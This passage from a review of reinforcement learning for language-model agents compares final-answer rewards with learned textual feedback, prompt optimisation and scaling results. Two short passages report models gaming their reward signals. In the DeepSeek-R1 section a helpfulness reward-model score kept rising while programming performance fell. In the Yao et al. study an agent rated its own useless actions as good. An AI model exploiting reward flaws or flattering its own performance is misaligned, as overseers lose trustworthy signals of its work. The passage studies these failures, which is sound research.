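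At the start of a rollout, semantic search finds a lesson that fits the task description, and the trainer adds it to the actor's prompt. The actor can also ask for advice partway through by describing where it is stuck. The actor learns from the final score as usual. The extractor is trained on a reward for each lesson. Each rollout that used the lesson counts as +1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed, and the reward is the average of these values across the batch. The extractor therefore has its own credit assignment problem, because a rollout with a good lesson can fail for unrelated reasons.

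Giving every rollout a lesson worked poorly because the actor came to depend on the lessons. Muhtar and colleagues therefore split each group of eight into four rollouts with a lesson and four without, and computed the advantages separately for each half. If three of the four guided rollouts succeed but only one of the unguided ones does, a common average of 0.5 gives every success an advantage of +0.5 and every failure −0.5 (before dividing by the standard deviation). Guided rollouts then average +0.25 and unguided ones −0.25, only because the lesson made the task easier. With separate averages, the unguided success gets +0.75, each guided success gets +0.25, and the advantages in each half average zero.

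Training collapsed when the halves shared an average. Muhtar and colleagues attribute the collapse to biased advantages, but by the earlier calculation, a shared baseline should barely change the expected update, so the added noise is a more likely cause.

They trained one actor on three tasks together and evaluated it with and without lessons in the prompt:

| Training | Lessons in the evaluation | MiniHack Room | WebShop | ALFWorld | Average |
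|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final rewards only | No | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Complementary RL | Yes | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Complementary RL | No | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Untrained extractor | Yes | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Untrained extractor | No | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Trained extractor, fixed actor | Yes | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The paper gives 0.75 as the average for final rewards only, but the three scores average 0.74. Complementary RL's lead is therefore about 0.09 with lessons and 0.04 without them, so a little under half of the improvement remained without the lessons. Hardly any remained on ALFWorld, where the difference between 0.72 and 0.74 is about three of the 134 test tasks, well within the noise.

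All the runs that trained the actor used the same batch size and number of steps, which comes to about 49,000 rollouts per run, so the gain is in sample efficiency. The comparison does not count the compute for a second model that reads every transcript, writes lessons and is also trained. Muhtar and colleagues report only that collecting rollouts took no longer than before.

The extractor's lessons could also have included knowledge that was not in the rollouts. Replacing the extractor with a 30-billion-parameter model raised performance by another 5 points on average, which fits this explanation, but a larger model may also be better at reading transcripts. Before training, the original 4-billion-parameter extractor produced lessons that made the actor much worse, so its existing knowledge was not enough to help. Its lessons became useful only after it was trained on how they affected the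 actor's results.

In separate runs on single tasks, the agent also needed only about two thirds as many actions on MiniHack Room and half as many on ALFWorld as the agent trained without lessons. On SWE-bench, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the actor, Complementary RL scored 3 percentage points higher than training on final rewards alone. The number of actions rose in this case because the agent less often submitted a repair before it had finished. For the SWE-bench runs, Muhtar and colleagues kept only 124 tasks that the untrained model could solve sometimes but not almost always. Final rewards already work fairly well on such tasks, so the experiment does not show how much lessons would help on harder repairs.

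Muhtar and colleagues tried to transfer more of the benefit into the actor's weights. They took guided rollouts that scored above the unguided average, deleted the lessons from them, and trained the actor to reproduce the rest. On MiniHack Room, this helped at first, but then training collapsed, which they suspect was due to poorly chosen settings. Unlike SDPO, this method imitates the whole rollout, including wasted turns. Hübotter and colleagues tried a similar approach, fine-tuning the student on solutions the teacher had written. It reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with SDPO's 48.8%, and needed twice as many generations.

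### Feedback that must lead to a better second attempt

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan et al., 2026) also trains a model to write advice, but about a single attempt instead of a collection of past ones. In its method, Bi-NAC, an actor answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the actor tries again. Only the second answer earns a reward, and both models learn from it.

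The method is meant for tasks where GRPO rarely gets a signal. Singh and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-1B on 200 Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, with four responses per group. Over the run, 83% of responses earned a reward of 0, and in 74% of groups all four responses earned the same reward. The model barely improved for about 600 steps. So many uniform groups mean that pass rates varied widely between tasks, as they did on ALFWorld.

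A correct comment is useless if the actor can't act on it. Bi-NAC therefore adds a term to the critic's objective that favors feedback the current actor can already use over feedback that only a better-trained actor could exploit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results with Llama-3.2-1B were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained actor, one attempt | 26.2% |
| GRPO, one attempt | 36.6% |
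| Trained actor, fixed request to try again | 39.6% |
| Both models trained, without the extra term | 41.8% |
| Bi-NAC | 46.6% |

The fixed request was only an instruction to think carefully and produce a correct output, so it gave the actor no information about the answer. A second attempt without any diagnosis therefore gains three of the ten points between GRPO and Bi-NAC.

The remaining gain seems to depend on the critic. Singh and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 11.4 points between Bi-NAC's first and second answers, so the first answers must have been right 35.2% of the time, slightly below GRPO's 36.6%. Training taught the critic to give useful advice and the actor to follow it, but the actor became no better at solving problems alone. With SDPO, by contrast, the gain remains even though the evaluation includes no feedback.

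The comparison accounts for some of the extra resources. A 1-billion-parameter actor with an equally large critic scored 46.6% after 16.5 hours of training, while a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 41.4% after 18.5 hours. The pair took 9.7 seconds to answer, compared with 8.3 for the larger model. A single 1-billion-parameter model in both roles did just as well as two, so the gain does not depend on a second set of weights. Muhtar and colleagues, however, could not get stable training until they gave the actor and the extractor separate weights.

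Other experiments use a much stronger critic. In *MulFeRL* (2026), GPT-4o writes the feedback. The paper gives SDPO and the other feedback methods the same rollout and feedback budgets, and normally evaluates the trained models without feedback. The feedback methods can therefore be compared with each other, but an advantage over plain GRPO would still include the benefit of GPT-4o's knowledge of the problems.

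### Editing the prompt instead of the weights

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. It runs the system on a few tasks, then has a language model diagnose what went wrong and rewrite part of the prompt, using the transcripts, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation task, even if another prompt has a higher average.

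The comparison with GRPO used Qwen3-8B and 24,000 GRPO rollouts per task:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
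| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average score was 54.9, compared with 48.9 for GRPO. GEPA used most of its rollouts to test prompts on the validation set. On four of the tasks, it needed only 6 to 179 training rollouts to match GRPO's best validation score.

The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO ended below its starting score on that task, so the figure compares GEPA with a run that didn't improve. On HotpotQA, GRPO gained one point after 24,000 rollouts. The GRPO runs trained only a LoRA adapter, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when training all the weights. Part of GEPA's lead may still come from a weak GRPO baseline, as in the WebShop comparisons with GiGPO.

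The starting prompts were also very short. The prompt for the second search in a HotpotQA question named only the inputs and the output. GEPA's version adds that the first search usually covers one part of the question and that the second should look for what is still missing. A developer could have written this in advance, but GRPO trained the model without it. Part of GEPA's gain therefore comes from filling in an incomplete task description.

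Even so, the transcripts must have contained usable information about the tasks, because GEPA had little else to work with besides the scores and evaluation text. The lessons were also general enough to help another model, since prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0.

The weights never change, so all of the improvement would be lost without the text. On AIME 2025, GRPO beat GEPA by six points, which suggests that better instructions could not replace training there. Complementary RL's results with a fixed actor are stronger evidence of this limit for agents. Even with lessons from a trained extractor, the actor reached only 0.13 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.72 when it was trained on final rewards alone.

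### How wrong diagnoses and stale lessons do harm

The noise in final scores tends to cancel over many rollouts, but errors in a diagnosis don't cancel if the model keeps making the same one. Suppose the agent in the tomato task rereads its transcript and mistakenly concludes that it tried the wrong burner. Training on this conclusion would make it try more burners, and a thousand more rollouts with the same diagnosis would only strengthen the habit. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO's advantages are unbiased and SDPO's are biased. Mixing some of GRPO's signal into SDPO helped their smallest model, whose diagnoses were least reliable, and slightly hurt the stronger ones.

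*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent playing a TextWorld cooking game. After each rollout, the agent read the whole transcript and rated each of its actions as good or bad. It rated 81% of its "inventory" commands, which only list what the agent is carrying, as good. When these ratings served as rewards, the command's share of all actions grew to 24%.

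Yao and colleagues blame this bias for a large loss of performance. In their main results with Llama-3-8B, PPO with the biased ratings achieved 28.5% of the validation goals, compared with 27.9% for PPO without ratings, so the bias mostly prevented a gain rather than making the agent worse. To correct it, they add a reward for the whole rollout based on how closely the agent's average rating matches the share of points it earned. The reward is +1 if the two differ by at most 0.1 and falls to −1 if they differ by 0.6 or more, so an agent that rates itself highly throughout a failed rollout loses reward. With this correction, the score rose to 34.7%.

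A model that teaches itself can also reinforce its own errors from one update to the next. When Hübotter and colleagues used the student's latest weights for the teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Freezing the teacher gave 48.8%, and updating it slowly gave 49.3%. Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates did harm in mathematics. Each round made the student more confident, which made the next teacher more confident too.

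Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat the student's approach. When the teacher then wrote its own solution, it got the same environment output as the student in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when it had not seen the attempt.

Written lessons can also be wrong, even after validation. With a version of GEPA that also merges parts of different prompts, Qwen3-8B's score on IFBench fell from 36.9 to 28.2, although the final prompt had done best on the validation set. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA in reverse to search for prompts that lower performance. Adding a few irrelevant facts to the prompt, such as that honey never spoils, lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

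A lesson that was once correct can become harmful as the agent improves. In a pilot study on MiniHack Room, Muhtar and colleagues gave the actor a fixed collection of lessons from earlier rollouts. The actor learned faster at first, but the advantage shrank as training went on. For example, advice to move cautiously may help a beginner in a dark room full of traps but slows down an agent that already knows the way. Having an untrained extractor keep adding lessons during training helped only slightly.

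With three tasks at once, the untrained extractor hurt the actor's performance, and lessons from one task appeared in another. Even without lessons in its prompt, the actor scored 0.54, far below the 0.74 from final rewards alone, so the bad advice had affected what it learned. Splitting the groups probably hurt too, since groups of four are more often uniform than groups of eight. But Complementary RL split its groups in the same way and still performed better, so the main difference is the quality of the lessons.

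Muhtar and colleagues also tried letting the actor judge each lesson before using it. They gave the actor its current success rate on the task, and it could accept, rewrite or reject the lesson. This raised success on MiniHack Room, mostly early in training, when lessons were often broadly right but did not quite fit the situation. They left this step out of their main experiments because every rollout had to wait for it.

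## What large training runs show about final rewards alone

Most of the experiments so far used tens of thousands of rollouts or fewer. Developers have also trained models on millions of math and programming rollouts, scoring only the final answer, and accuracy rose by tens of percentage points. Models can therefore learn a great deal from a sparse reward, though there is less evidence of this for agents. Each further gain also tends to require several times as much computation as the one before.

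### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made it by training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, with GRPO on math, programming and logic problems. The company skipped the usual supervised stage because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

Fixed rules assigned one reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the program on test cases. A second, equally weighted reward went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. This format reward didn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so only the first reward carried information about how to solve a problem.

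The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the easier problems quickly reached 90% to 95%. On the hardest of the five levels, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

This run generated 5.3 million responses, about 280 times as many rollouts as Liang and colleagues' GRPO runs on ALFWorld. But the model went through its questions only 1.6 times, with 16 responses each time, or about 26 attempts per question. By the earlier calculation, detecting a choice that adds 5 points to the success rate takes about 1,600 rollouts. The model could not have learned such choices from each question separately, so the evidence must have added up across questions.

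Final rewards also changed how the model reasoned. Words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward did not directly target them. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length jumped. The reward had not changed, so part of the improvement came from giving the model more room to reason.

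The run used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was only 3.75% of the computation spent on pretraining. After pretraining, the model already solved more than half of the hardest MATH problems, and at such pass rates a 0-or-1 reward carries close to its maximum of one bit of information.

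Leaked test questions could have inflated some of these scores. DeepSeek removed about six million math texts that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledges that its filter cannot catch paraphrases. The pretraining data also extend to July 2024, after that year's AIME. The questions for reinforcement learning came only from competitions before 2023, so they did not include that test. But reinforcement learning could have made the model better at reproducing solutions from its pretraining data.

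DeepSeek supplemented final-answer rewards when it trained R1, its main release. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and checking only the final answer does not prevent either problem. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised training on about 800,000 examples and a reward for keeping to one language. It also used learned reward models to score helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on these scores risked teaching the model to exploit their flaws. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

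### From long answers to agents

R1-Zero wrote one long response to each problem without interacting with an environment. Software engineering tasks are closer to agent work, and R1 improved less over the earlier DeepSeek-V3 on them than on contest problems. R1 scored 65.9% on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 36.2% for V3, and 49.2% on the engineering tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0%. DeepSeek explains that it had very little reinforcement learning data for engineering tasks, so the smaller gain does not show that final rewards work poorly on them.

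The agent experiments described earlier provide more direct evidence. Final rewards alone improved agents in text games, customer service and software repair, sometimes within a few thousand rollouts. But those runs were much smaller, and none was long enough to show whether the gains would continue over millions of rollouts.

Running that many rollouts takes a lot of time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, review measurements in which generating rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time per training step. In their own tests, the share was 49% with ordinary responses and 58% with longer reasoning. An agent also spends time rereading a growing history and waiting for its tools. One slow rollout can hold up the whole batch if the trainer waits for every rollout to finish before updating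 the model.

### How gains grow with computation

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how final-reward training scales. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practiced math problems, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per step. They measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had held out, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

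R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computation used, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model makes 10% of the gain by a third of C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid. Going from 90% to 99% of the gain therefore takes more than twice as much computation as reaching 90%.

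Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, then continued the run to 100,000, and the later results closely followed the prediction. Final rewards can therefore produce steady improvement over a very long run. But the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because including them made the fits less stable, so they provide little information about the early phase of training.

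A plateau can have causes other than the reward. The software that generated responses and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same rewards. The starting model also mattered. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning computation and had a much higher ceiling.

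Leaving zero-variance groups out of the loss also raised the estimated ceiling, as did dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. These estimates came from fairly short runs. When Khatri and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time from the full recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, most versions approached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Based on repeated runs, the uncertainty in the ceiling is about 0.02, so the effect of any single ingredient on it is uncertain.

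Other researchers have described the gains with a straight line, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this line with an S-curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on 48,000 math problems and once with 5,000 programming problems added. Up to step 200, by which point training had used 1.6 million responses (8,192 per step), the line and the S-curve fitted almost equally well, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

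They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The math run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions held up well for math but were less reliable for programming and planning. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta also reported straight-line gains in training scores when it announced its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Whether gains continue or flatten thus depends on the run, but even on the straight line, each further gain of the same size requires doubling the computation again.

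### Ord's estimate and what happened next

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord uses charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to estimate how much compute this takes. On the o1 chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model reason 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. On a chart for o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase.

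Ord concludes that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much reasoning. Early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimated that leading developers were close to using equal amounts for both, and that matching the jump between two generations of GPT models would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

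The charts support the claim that further gains require increasing amounts of computation, but they don't show that final rewards are the reason. Ord compares more training with longer reasoning, not sparse rewards with dense ones. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, and the remaining problems tend to be the hardest, so gains would probably slow under any reward. The horizontal axis of such charts shows computation, which can grow even when the number of rollouts does not. R1-Zero's responses became much longer during training, so each rollout took more computation toward the end. The million-fold estimate also assumes that training methods stay the same, but even a small change, such as Khatri and colleagues' use of more precise arithmetic, can raise the ceiling.

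In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss, the error in predicting ordinary text, does not register what reinforcement learning adds. The figures show how large that addition can be. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the article, lists the losses alongside an index of overall capability:

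| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 scored higher, so training after pretraining added more capability than GPT-4.5's better pretraining did. The table does not show how much of this came from final rewards. The reasoning models also wrote far longer answers, and Ord estimates that in the first such models, longer answers contributed more to the gains than improvement at a fixed answer length did.

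Rapid progress in such domains has changed some forecasts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because of its progress in domains where results can be verified, which are also where final rewards are easiest to provide. But this forecast is about capability, and a capable model may still have needed an enormous number of attempts. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

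### Whether longer tasks change the curve

Khatri and colleagues raised the response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model learned more slowly at first, but it eventually overtook the one with the shorter limit and approached a higher ceiling. This matches R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200. In both cases, though, the problems stayed the same and the model just had more room to solve them. Agent tasks, by contrast, are often long because they require more actions, each of which can go wrong.

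*Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training agents, cites a more relevant result from 2023. Hilton and colleagues found that task length changed the coefficient of the scaling law for reinforcement learning but not its exponent. If a longer task took five times as much computation to reach one level of performance, it would also take five times as much to reach any higher level, so the relative penalty for length would not grow as the model improved.

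This fits the earlier estimate that the noise in an update grows about linearly with the number of turns, since averaging out a fixed multiple of noise takes a fixed multiple of rollouts. But the multiple can be large. In the earlier chain of correct actions, going from 20 steps to 50 at the same accuracy per step raised the number of groups needed for a first success from 11 to 8,800. The work from 2023 also predates today's language-model agents, and Khatri and colleagues leave agents and multi-turn tasks to future research.

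### What training draws out of the base model

The experiments with tiny adapters suggested that the base model often already has the necessary skill and only needs to use it more. Cheng and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing the strategies in 16 responses per question before and after math training. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, in all 16 responses.

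In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used strategies that the base model had not. This doesn't prove that training created them, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model shows how practice on one problem can then change performance on another. They treat a response as the choice of a strategy followed by its execution. If the model trains on a single problem x, its chance of choosing strategy z on a different problem x′ becomes

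π_new(z | x′) ∝ π_old(z | x′) · [π_new(z | x) / π_old(z | x)]^c

where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose there are two strategies, c is 0.5, and the model starts out choosing the first strategy 20% of the time on both problems. If training raises this to 90% on x, it rises to 60% on x′ without any practice there.

This could explain how reinforcement learning on a single math problem can raise scores on many others. Training on one problem cannot teach a model much mathematics, but it can make a generally useful approach more common. The same shift hurts performance on problems that need the second strategy, whose share falls from 80% to 40%. In the experiments, math training improved performance on some other tasks and worsened it on others.

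If training mainly redistributes existing strategies, it may not help with problems the base model cannot solve at all. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On most benchmarks, especially in math, training made the model's answers more reliable but less varied, so it did better than the base model when each had one attempt but solved fewer problems when each had 1,024.

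A planning task called BoxNet showed the opposite pattern. Training on math alone raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024 attempts. The untrained model had failed about two thirds of the problems in all 1,024 attempts, so training on only those problems would have produced almost no successes to reward. Training on math made some of them solvable. The base-model barrier discussed earlier is less of an obstacle when tasks have enough in common for progress on one to carry over to another.

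### The missing comparison

Gholipour and colleagues define the efficiency of a training strategy by the resources it needs to first reach a chosen level of quality. A direct test of final rewards would compare the resources needed when the same base model is trained on the same tasks with final rewards and with richer feedback. None of the large runs described here includes this comparison. R1-Zero has no counterpart trained on graded steps, and Khatri and colleagues leave dense rewards to future research.

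Results from different projects cannot replace such a test because the base models, tasks and software all differ. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient and found only 12 with reported figures for both how many fewer resources rollouts used and how much less rollout work the model needed to learn. Companies also tend to keep the training curves of their leading models confidential, as Ord notes, so outsiders often cannot tell how much final rewards improved a model.

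The smaller experiments with denser rewards do not settle the question either, because an early lead can disappear with more training. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches and short responses looked better at first but led to performance that levelled off lower. Step scores or written feedback could likewise give a large advantage over the first few thousand rollouts and little or none later. Their advantage could instead grow on tasks where the model almost never succeeds by chance.

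The published runs probably make final rewards look more effective than a random sample of runs would. Developers choose tasks with answers that a program can check and models that already solve some of them. They also test a method on a small scale before paying for a large run. DeepSeek first tried its approach on a model with about 30 billion parameters and moved to the full-size model after promising results. Khatri and colleagues report that some designs they tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. A company whose run fails this way has little reason to publish it.
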